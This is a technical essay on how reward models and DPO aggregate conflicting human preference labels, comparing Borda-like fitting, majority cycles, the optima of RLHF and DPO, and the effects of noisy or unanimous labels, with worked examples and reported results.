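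Lopsided counts arise easily because developers usually take both answers in a pair from the model they are about to train. A model that writes B ten times as often as A or C would produce the counts of 100, 100 and 10 above. A scores well because it beats B, the model's usual answer, and C scores badly because it loses to B. With that model as the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, training raises A from 8% of answers to about 95%. If the developers then collected new comparisons from the trained model, most would involve A, and C would rank first. Dong and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind can settle only where every answer the model still gives has the same score.

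Equal counts don't remove luck either. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, note that in a symmetrical cycle the randomness of training will probably leave one answer with a slightly higher reward, and the policy will then favour it for no good reason. With 100 labels per pair, sampling error alone typically creates a gap of about 0.15 between two of the scores, which becomes odds of 4.5 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$.

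Most cycles aren't symmetrical, and in those the scores differ even with unlimited, perfectly balanced data. In the previous section's cycle among groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, A beats B with 65% of the vote, yet B's fitted score is 0.07 higher than A's because B beats C with 80%. A policy with $\beta = 0.1$ that started with equal probabilities for A and B would choose B about twice as often as A.

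### Average win rates outrank majorities

The same thing happens without any cycle. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores, provided that every pair is equally common and each answer is free to have its own score:

$$r(y_i) > r(y_j) \iff B_i > B_j,$$

where $B_i$ is the Borda score of $y_i$.

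This follows from the equation above. With equal counts, $n_{ij}$ cancels. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if each answer were also compared with itself and won half the time, makes the left side $\sum_j \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ over all the answers, including $i$. This is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every answer, so the answer that wins more often on average must have the higher score. A similar argument covers pairs sampled independently from one model. The average then weights each opponent by how often the model writes it, so the reward model ranks answers by how often they beat answers sampled from that model.

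Borda scores can overrule a majority, as the five-person example at the end of the first section showed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same pattern to criticise RLHF. In their example about favourite colours, two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| Colour | Wins over red | Wins over green | Wins over blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
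| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Blue is the first choice of three people out of five, so it beats each of the other colours, but red wins the Borda count. A fitted Bradley-Terry model scores red 0.31 above blue, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue when only 40% do. If the colours start with equal probabilities, a policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would answer "red" about 95% of the time.

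As in the first section's example, the result depends on an option that nobody ranks first, here green. Each near-copy of green added to the dataset, such as a slightly different shade, gives red five more wins and blue only three. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies and proposes a version that gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset. This stops copies from shifting the scores, but blue would still lose, because one green is enough for red to win.

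Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the choice of red counterintuitive, and anyone who thinks a majority should prevail will agree. But red is the first or second choice of all five people, while two of them like blue least, so someone who wants a model to avoid answers that many users dislike might well choose red. The dependence on green is harder to defend, but it is not unique to Borda counting. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any rule for combining rankings of three or more options into one has some such dependence, unless it ignores unanimous preferences or lets one person dictate the result. The stronger complaint is that developers rarely choose between these principles. They minimise a loss designed to filter random errors out of a shared set of values, and get a Borda count as a by-product.

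### Do suitable scores exist?

In the colour example, the scores blue 3, red 2 and green 1 agree with every majority, but the fit doesn't return them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, barring exact ties, such scores exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. When there is no cycle, the number of other answers each answer beats works as its score.

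Checking for cycles of three is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Longer cycles can be reduced to cycles of three in the same way.

How likely is a cycle? The paper first draws the population shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, and about 6% of the draws give a cycle. It then turns to panels of at least three labellers who each rank $n$ answers, and proves that

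$$\Pr(\text{at least one cycle}) \;\geq\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. As the number of answers grows, a cycle becomes practically certain. To see why, let three labellers rank answers completely at random. Any given three answers then form a majority cycle one time in 18. Four answers contain only four such triples, but nine answers contain 84, so on average between four and five of them are cycles.

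People don't rank answers at random, so the paper extends the result to the Luce model. Each answer $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, and a labeller builds a ranking from the top by drawing answers one at a time, with probability proportional to weight. Answers with higher weights tend to come first, but any order is possible. The bound still holds if the weights stay between fixed limits, although its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labellers. The paper concludes that a reward model will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences.

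That conclusion is much too strong for the Luce model it rests on. Under this model, the probability that a person ranks $i$ above $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores $\log \lambda_i$. A reward model could therefore fit the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear only in the votes of finite panels, for the same reason that a few labels per pair can produce false cycles. For a fixed set of answers with different $\lambda$ values, the cycles disappear as the panel grows.

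The theorem also depends heavily on the limits on the weights. If a thousand answers have to fit into a fixed range of quality, many of them will be almost equally good, and a small panel's majority votes will easily form cycles among some of those. Such cycles do little harm, because it hardly matters which of several equally good answers the model gives. The Luce model also assumes that all labellers draw from the same weights, so it leaves out groups with lasting differences in taste, which could produce cycles that survive in a large population. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to treat the majority of three labellers as the truth, but it is little help in estimating how often whole populations have cyclic preferences. Direct evidence on that is scarce, as the previous section explained.

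### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, try to explain why RLHF works as well as it does when the standard fit can overrule majorities. They look to how developers collect labels. Most pairs get a single label, because a second opinion on every pair would double the cost of annotation. Xiao and colleagues assume that every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label. They prove that the fit then gives the top score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one, and reproduces the majority ranking, if the majorities form one.

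The proof works because a single label per pair makes each win rate either 0 or 1. An answer's Borda score is then the number of opponents it beats, so an answer that beats all of them must come first. If the three labels form a cycle, each answer has one win and all three scores are equal.

However, each "majority" in this theorem is just one person's label, so the Condorcet winner it recovers from the labels may not be the population's. In the colour example, suppose a randomly chosen member of the group of five labels each pair. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and red wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 1, or 40%. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. Blue, the majority's favourite, therefore comes first less often than red. A reward model also generalises across similar prompts instead of learning separate scores for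 each, so single labels on a thousand similar prompts act much like a thousand labels on one prompt, and the Borda result applies again.

Xiao and colleagues have a better remedy for data with several labels per pair, which is to replace those labels with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The scores then rank answers by how many opponents each one beats by majority, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so the fit puts blue first. In a three-way cycle, each answer beats one other, so the scores are equal. Some public datasets already merge their labels this way.

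However, the method gives a 51% majority the same weight as a unanimous vote. When the group is split 60 to 40, the training data does not record the preference of the 40%. The method also needs enough labels to identify the majority. With three labels from randomly chosen people, the vote between blue and red gives the wrong majority 35% of the time. Xiao and colleagues name the need for many more labels as their main limitation.

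### Scores computed from features

All these results assume that each answer can have whatever score fits best. A real reward model computes its scores from an embedding, an internal representation of the text. If two answers have the same embedding, they must get the same score, and the model cannot detect a cycle that depends on telling them apart. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable part of the loss into the loss from embeddings that don't distinguish answers well enough and the loss from preferences that no scores can fit. They measured both on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the embeddings grew, the first loss fell and the second rose, both for reward models and for DPO's implicit reward.

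Their total was often lowest at a medium size, which they present as an argument against ever-richer embeddings. But a richer embedding can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so with a perfect, unrestricted fit the total on the same data could not rise. If it does rise, the fitting or restrictions on the scores must be at least part of the cause.

Computing scores from features can also produce errors worse than overruling a majority. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Their first requirement, Pareto optimality, is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Their second, pairwise majority consistency, is that if the majorities form a ranking, and some choice of weights can produce it, the fitted model returns that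 ranking. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses can violate both requirements. Earlier work had shown that majority consistency could fail when some pairs were compared more often than others. Ge and colleagues prove that it can fail even when every pair is equally common and everyone supplies a complete ranking.

One version of the example has four answers, each described by two features, plus near-copies of *a* and *b*. Two thirds of people want as much as possible of both features together. The other third care only about having as little as possible of the first feature.

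| Answer | Features | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c′* | (−0.001, 0.002) | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0005 |

Everyone prefers *c′* to *c*, but the fit ranks *c* higher. The votes on *a*, *b* and *c* determine the weights almost entirely, and equal gaps between those three fit the votes best. Since *a* and *b* differ only in the first feature, that feature must account for the whole gap between them. It then accounts for the gap between *b* and *c* as well, which leaves almost no weight for the second feature. The difference between *c* and *c′* is so small that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

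An error of 0.0005 in the score is harmless in itself, but a reward model has to score answers that weren't in its training data. Everyone would prefer an answer with features (−1, 2) to *c* by a wide margin, yet the same weights give that answer a score of −0.46. If the reference policy gave both answers equal probability, a policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would favour *c* by about 100 to 1.

Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice restores majority consistency for these reward models too, but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule limited to weighted sums can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair. They construct another rule that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put there. It never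 places an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. The rule runs in polynomial time, but it searches over rankings, so developers can't simply substitute it for the loss in an ordinary training run.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, keep the ordinary loss and ask what else could change. Their "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each corresponding to a direction in the embedding. Unanimity is a more realistic test for a few principles than for a large group of people, who will rarely all agree about a pair of answers. When unanimity is violated, an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

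A more flexible reward model doesn't rule this out. Hollender and Kraiczy find violations for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer, but they have to build a new example for each size of model. For polynomials of degree $d$, the example contains $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. These examples don't show how often a large network trained on ordinary data would make such a mistake.

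Changing the data does help. When principles conflict, large weights raise the loss because they make the model badly wrong about one side of each dispute. This limits the size of the weights, so the fit prioritises the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are those in common directions and those between answers that lie far apart in the embedding. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which the differences between answers point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. They prove that a reward model that is linear in the embedding then satisfies Pareto optimality, even for comparisons it has never seen, as long as at least two principles differ. In such a dataset, the loss for each principle depends only on the length of the weight vector and its angle to that principle. If the weights went against a direction that every principle favours, tilting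 them towards it would lower the loss for all the principles, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

Both conditions matter. Pareto optimality can fail if the lengths vary with direction, even when the directions are perfectly uniform. Developers could meet the length condition by rescaling every difference to the same length before computing the loss, but covering all directions evenly is much harder in an embedding with thousands of dimensions. Even a dataset that met both conditions would not guarantee majority consistency. The proof also assumes a fixed embedding, but developers usually train a reward model's embedding along with its final layer, so a dataset that covers every direction evenly at the start of training may not do so by the end.

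## Why DPO and RLHF learn different models from the same comparisons

DPO and RLHF ended at the same policy on the cycles in the previous section because both fit one score per answer. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the two methods share an optimum even when the Bradley-Terry model is false, provided that some finite set of scores fits the comparisons best. Conflicting labels alone therefore don't give the methods different optima.

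The proof relies on ideal conditions. The reward model must be able to give each answer any score, and the policy must be able to match any probability distribution over answers. The data must cover every answer the policy might give, with enough labels that the best-fitting scores are finite. Training must also find the exact optimum of each loss. Real training never fully meets these conditions. A language model can write far more answers than it has parameters, a dataset contains only a few answers per prompt, and developers stop training early.

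### A policy that can't express the scores

Because a language model uses the same parameters for every answer, raising the probability of one answer also changes others. Some sets of implicit rewards are therefore out of its reach. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO picks, from the policies within reach, the one that minimises

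$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\hat p_{ij}\big),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the true share that $i$ wins, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the share that the implicit rewards predict. If the true rewards are within reach, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the policy must get some pairs wrong, and the counts determine which.

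Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)}{e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1}.$$

The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, where each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Raising $\theta$ favours the first answer over the second, and lowering it does the reverse. Both answers have higher rewards than the third, but the policy can't raise both of their probabilities much relative to it.

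Suppose the dataset has 50 comparisons of the first answer with the third, and five of each remaining pair. With $\beta = 1$, DPO converges to $\theta = 0.40$.

| Comparison | Count | True share | DPO's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over third | 50 | 73% | 60% |
| First over second | 5 | 27% | 69% |
| Second over third | 5 | 88% | 40% |

The 50 comparisons dominate the loss, and the only way to predict them better is to raise $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the best answer. The trained policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. Its average reward is 0.895, so training has made the model worse. With ten comparisons of each pair instead, the probabilities are 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the average reward rises to 1.17.

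RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model can give each answer its own score. With enough labels, the reward model then recovers the true rewards from either dataset. Reinforcement learning with the same one-parameter policy and $\beta = 1$ gives the best answer a probability of 67% and reaches an average reward of 1.42. With accurate scores and exact optimisation, RLHF can't lower the average reward below the reference policy's, because the policy can always stay at the reference with no KL penalty.

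A smaller $\beta$ makes DPO's mistake more extreme. In this example the comparisons determine the product $\beta\theta$, so lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises $\theta$ to 4 and reduces the best answer's probability to 0.03%. The reference policy gives every answer a probability of one third, so poor coverage isn't the cause.

The example uses a policy with one parameter, far simpler than a language model with billions, and the 10-to-1 imbalance in the counts is deliberate. It proves that the failure is possible, but we can't use it to estimate how much damage DPO does in ordinary training.

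### Adding conflict to the example

One set of rewards explained all the preferences in this example, with no conflict beyond the random variation that the Bradley-Terry model allows. DPO went wrong because of the policy and the counts. Different kinds of conflict change the result in different ways.

Random label errors pull every win rate towards 50%. If a fifth of the labels in the unbalanced dataset are flipped, DPO still favours the wrong answer but gives it a probability of 41% instead of 47%. The average reward is 0.93, higher than with clean labels, because the policy has moved less in the wrong direction.

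Some dataset builders drop pairs on which annotators disagree strongly, which changes the comparison counts and therefore the weights in DPO's projection. In the unbalanced dataset, for instance, dropping the five comparisons between the first and second answers would raise the first answer's probability to 58%. A sufficiently flexible reward model would still recover the true rewards from the remaining pairs. The same applies when groups disagree and most of the pairs come from one group's favourite topics or styles.

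When preferences form a cycle, even an unlimited policy is misspecified. Suppose the one-parameter policy learns from the previous section's unbalanced cycle, with A, B and C in the places of the first, second and third answers. At $\beta = 1$, DPO gives A a probability of 37% and RLHF gives it 45%. It's no longer clear that RLHF's result is better, since its reward model favours A only because the dataset has so few comparisons with C, which beats A. Getting closer to RLHF's optimum is an improvement only when the reward model's scores reflect what people prefer.

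### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each answer's implicit reward during training to account for differences in reward that the policy can't express. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, to a first approximation, wouldn't change RLHF's optimal policy if added to the reward.

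In the three-answer example, this rule requires the first two answers to have the same offset. At $\theta = -0.5$ the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding 1.5 to the first two gives exactly 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO finds this solution with either set of counts. The policy gives the best answer a probability of 51%, for an average reward of 1.20. This is below RLHF's 1.42 because the approximation behind the rule is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near its starting point.

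Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. They also tested whether a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave preferred answers higher probability than rejected ones. After training on UltraFeedback, its accuracy fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO.

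These are large gains, but the experiments didn't include RLHF, so they can't establish that AuxDPO works by moving the policy closer to RLHF's solution. AuxDPO also used much more memory, about 82 gigabytes on most of the GPUs compared with 29 for DPO. Its effect on conflicting labels is unknown. The practical version gives every record its own offsets, even when two records have contradictory labels for the same pair. The offsets might therefore absorb either a labelling error or a minority's real preference.

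### Which model is too limited?

The comparison so far has assumed a perfect reward model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) consider limits on the reward model or the policy, with unlimited data and exact optimisation. They assume that a true reward exists and judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
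|---|---|---|
| Can express the true reward | Can express the best policy | Both methods find the best policy |
| Can express it | Too limited | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, sometimes better |
| Too limited | Can express it | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, sometimes better |
| Too limited | Too limited | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

One example illustrates both middle rows. Two answers are equally good and a third is worse, but the model's features place the third exactly halfway between the other two. As with the one-parameter policy above, a policy limited to those features can raise the probability of one good answer only by lowering that of the other. DPO stays at equal probabilities because any change that improves its predictions for one good answer makes them worse for the other. RLHF can do better by making one good answer likely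 and the other unlikely, which also makes the bad answer rare.

This only happens if the reward gap between good and bad answers is more than three times $\beta$. Otherwise the KL penalty outweighs the gain and RLHF also leaves the model unchanged. With a gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF puts more than 99.9% of the probability on one of the good answers, and the reward doesn't determine which. The average reward is clearly higher than with DPO. But "equally good" here means that the two answers split the vote 50–50. If half the users really prefer each answer, the RLHF model almost never gives one half the answer they prefer.

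Suppose the reward model has the limited features and the policy can represent any distribution over the answers. The third answer's score must be the average of the other two, so the best fit gives all three the same score and RLHF learns nothing from the comparisons. DPO has no separate reward model, so it doesn't lose the information about which answers are better. At $\beta = 1$ it gives each good answer 42% and the bad one 16%, which is optimal.

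Reward models are often smaller than the policy, so they may be the more common limit in practice. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of up to 175 billion parameters. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is harder to learn. A reward model scores a finished answer once, while a policy writes one token at a time and, to match the best policy, must estimate at every token how good the possible continuations are. The best policy can therefore be much more complicated than the reward, and a policy network is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size.

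Shi and colleagues tested these cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing half its layers and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited. DPO did better whenever the reward model was limited, even if the policy was limited too. These runs used online DPO, which collects new pairs during training, so they don't isolate the effect of removing the reward model.

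They also suggest that the theory explains some earlier results. DPO beat PPO in an experiment in the original DPO paper, which used a reward model they consider weak, while RLHF won in other studies where it had a strong one. This reading is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

None of the four rows covers a cycle, because they all assume a true reward and a cycle has none. The last row is the closest, because neither model can fit a cycle, however large the model is. If one model is more restricted than the other, the two methods can produce different policies, but there is no true reward to judge which is better.

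### How much data each method needs

Even when both models are adequate, the methods can differ in how quickly they learn. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) derives error bounds for reward models and policies that are linear in fixed features. With $n$ comparisons and a fixed $\beta$, the statistical part of the error behaves roughly as

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{d_R/n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } d_P/n,$$

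where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of features in the reward model and the policy. If these are equal, RLHF has the smaller bound when there are fewer comparisons than features, and DPO has the smaller one when there are more. Language models usually have far more parameters than comparisons, which favours RLHF, as does a reward that needs fewer features than the policy. If the reward model can't express the true reward, however, RLHF has an extra error that more data won't remove. DPO can shrink its own extra error by adjusting $\beta$, as long as the policy class contains the optimum.

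Shi and colleagues find a gap even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features, $d$. In their example, an answer is two tokens long and only $k$ features affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted to use this sparsity has an error of about $k \log d / n$. DPO can't match it, because the policy for the first token also depends on the reward expected from the second, which involves all the other features. Its error is at least of order $d/n$ when $n$ is large enough.

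This advantage is hard to obtain because training the reward model requires a search for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features to choose from. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. When there is enough data for their lower bound for DPO to apply, this is no better than what they prove for DPO. In their experiment, however, an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and its lead grew as the data shrank.

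All these rates assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Random label errors bring the win rates closer to 50%, so either method needs more comparisons to find the same difference.

### Unanimous labels

The shared optimum also requires a finite best fit, which may not exist when every label on a pair favours the same answer. The DPO loss for such a pair is $-\log \sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it, and the rejected answer's probability goes to zero as the gap goes to infinity.

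Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty can't stop DPO from pushing the policy to an extreme when labels are unanimous. In DPO, $\beta$ only determines how far the policy must move to produce a given reward gap between two responses. With labels split 70 to 30, the best gap is 0.85, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. With unanimous labels, no finite gap is best, so the policy reaches the same extreme for every $\beta$.

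Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three randomly chosen annotators will all choose A 51% of the time. If each pair has only one label, every pair is unanimous. Language models generalise between similar prompts, so opposing labels on similar prompts can limit the gap between A and B, but they are not guaranteed to.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three answers, labelling each pair once: A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO gave A almost all the probability at every $\beta$ they tried. If the last label had been C over A, the three labels would have formed a cycle and the optimum would have been the reference policy. A finite fit exists when a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other, so the KL penalty depends on contradictory labels to work.

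RLHF may suffer less from this problem. Its reward model has the same loss and would also need infinite scores to fit unanimous labels perfectly, but in practice developers regularise reward models and stop training them early, which keeps the scores finite. If the reward model stops at a gap of 2, reinforcement learning has a finite optimum, which changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.2 at $\beta = 10$. Underfitting the reward model therefore allows the KL penalty to still limit how far the policy moves.

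DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Developers can stop DPO early too, but the stopping point determines both how much the model learns from the labels and how far the policy moves. Azar and colleagues suggest that an underfitted reward model explains RLHF's robustness, but they did not test this, since their experiments had no RLHF runs. They also propose a different loss, IPO, which keeps the gap finite.

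### When the reference policy prefers the rejected answer

DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference policy, so a policy can have a low loss and still prefer the wrong answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from the formula for RLHF's best policy, which implies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

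If the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the reward term can't reverse that preference. Suppose the log-odds are 12 in favour of the rejected answer, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. The reward term is then 10, so the best policy still prefers the rejected answer by $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1. When a policy reaches this point, its DPO loss on the pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31. The pair's weight in each training step has also shrunk, which slows further progress.

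For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, Yang and colleagues found that the reward term was too small for 45.5% of pairs. It averaged only 0.20, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 47. Part of that spread probably reflects length, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and longer answers tend to have much lower totals. A model that gives a rejected answer the higher probability doesn't necessarily write bad answers most of the time.

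The formula describes RLHF's optimum, so RLHF can also end up preferring the rejected answer, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They nonetheless state as a theorem that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the best policy prefers the human-preferred answer in every pair. Their proof that the methods differ relies on every pair having labels in one direction only, in which case DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows towards infinity. With such labels, DPO departs from a finite RLHF optimum whether or not the condition holds. If the labels go both ways at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts, an unrestricted DPO policy has the same optimum as RLHF, even for pairs that violate the condition. Yang and colleagues are therefore right that DPO can improve its loss while still preferring rejected answers, but this isn't what makes it differ from RLHF.

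A poor reference policy seems to matter in practice. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the rest. The resulting models won 15% to 17% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a model, after correcting for length. Models trained with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), won 24% to 28%. CPO requires the implicit reward gap to exceed a margin, which keeps the training signal strong for longer.

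When people disagree, the margin makes CPO exaggerate the majority's preference. On a pair that splits 70 to 30, a margin of 1 raises the best-fitting gap from 0.85 to 1.43, equivalent to an 81% majority. CPO would also exaggerate a consistent labelling error that affected most of the labels on a pair.

### Fixed answers and new ones

The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of answers in the dataset. Suppose three answers start with equal probability, and the dataset compares only the first two, with the first preferred 70% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is at its minimum whether the model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0 or 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO. In a real model, the starting point and the shared parameters determine where the remaining probability goes. Even the preferred answer can become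 less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

RLHF does determine the third answer's probability, because the reward model gives that answer a score. The KL penalty also applies to whatever the policy generates, including answers that nobody compared. But the third answer's score is a guess based on other answers. If it equals the second answer's score, the third answer ends up with a probability of 23%. If the reward model overrates the third answer by 3 points, that probability rises to 86%.

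Unless developers collect more labels, the reward model in RLHF therefore scores the policy's new answers based on human comparisons of old ones, even though training is on-policy. Any compromise the model learned between conflicting preferences also carries over to the new scores. If half the annotators liked detailed answers and half liked short ones, the reward model has to extrapolate from that split to score an answer twice as long as any in the data, and both groups may disagree with the result.

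Online DPO addresses the gap in coverage by sampling pairs from the current policy and obtaining labels for them. Shi and colleagues study a version that sometimes draws both answers from the current policy, and sometimes draws one from a policy pushed further from the reference and the other from a policy pulled back towards it. They prove that training on such pairs approximates RLHF with the true reward, as long as the implicit rewards are already close to the true ones. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow. In their experiments with rewards scaled by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF's advantage was clearest at the largest scale.

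New samples can't fix a policy that is too limited. In the example with two good answers and one bad one, online DPO, like ordinary DPO, keeps the probabilities equal. But Shi and colleagues show that when the reward model and policy have the same limits, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because its errors are then on answers that the current policy rarely gives.

These results also assume that there is a true reward for the implicit rewards to approach. New labels can correct a reward model's wrong estimate for an answer nobody had compared, but when preferences form a cycle, they may only move the policy from one answer to the next, as in the previous section.

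## Training on flipped and contradictory labels

Suppose five people compare two answers and three of them prefer A. If all five labels go into training, they pull in opposite directions, and a little algebra gives the compromise. Let $g$ be A's score minus B's, using the reward model's scores in RLHF and the implicit rewards in DPO. With $k$ of $n$ labels for A, both methods minimise

$$L(g) = -k\log\sigma(g) - (n-k)\log\sigma(-g).$$

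The slope of this loss is $n\sigma(g) - k$. It is zero when $\sigma(g) = k/n$, so the best gap is

$$g = \log\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

A vote of 3 to 2 gives a gap of about 0.41, a vote of 4 to 1 gives 1.39, and an even split gives zero. The gap stops growing because a label has more weight when the model assigns it a lower probability. At a gap of 0.41, each of the three labels for A has a weight of 0.4 and each of the two labels for B has a weight of 0.6, so both sides total 1.2.

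When labels split evenly between answers A and B, the policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. A narrow majority can still change these odds a lot. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 3-to-2 majority for A multiplies the odds of A against B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

This compromise occurs only if the data include the contradictory labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that if developers merge the five votes into one majority label, a 3-to-2 vote looks the same as a 5-to-0 vote. Collecting a single label per pair also hides the split. In both cases, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows.

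Similar prompts can restore some of the lost information. If annotators split 60–40 on many of them and one randomly chosen annotator labels each, 40% of the labels favour the less popular side, which keeps the gap near 0.41. Majority labels restore less of this information. With five annotators per pair, 68% of the majority labels favour the more popular side, which raises the gap to 0.77.

Labelling errors can produce the same split as honest disagreement, as the first section explained. If a share $p$ of people prefer A and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong at random, the share of labels for A is

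$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* gives a small example with a single pair and one right answer. When each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the fitted probability of preferring the right answer settles at $1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, random errors therefore shrink the gap in preference between two answers without reversing it, and a model trained on unlimited labels would still rank each pair correctly. But real datasets usually have one label for each pair, and a large network can memorise the wrong ones.

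### How far performance falls

Researchers usually study labelling errors by flipping labels, or swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* flipped labels at random in two human-labelled datasets, one of helpful dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5 compared the trained models' answers with those from the model before preference training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained models won.

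| Model and task | Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| | Reward model | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | DPO | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| | Reward model | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| | Reward model | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
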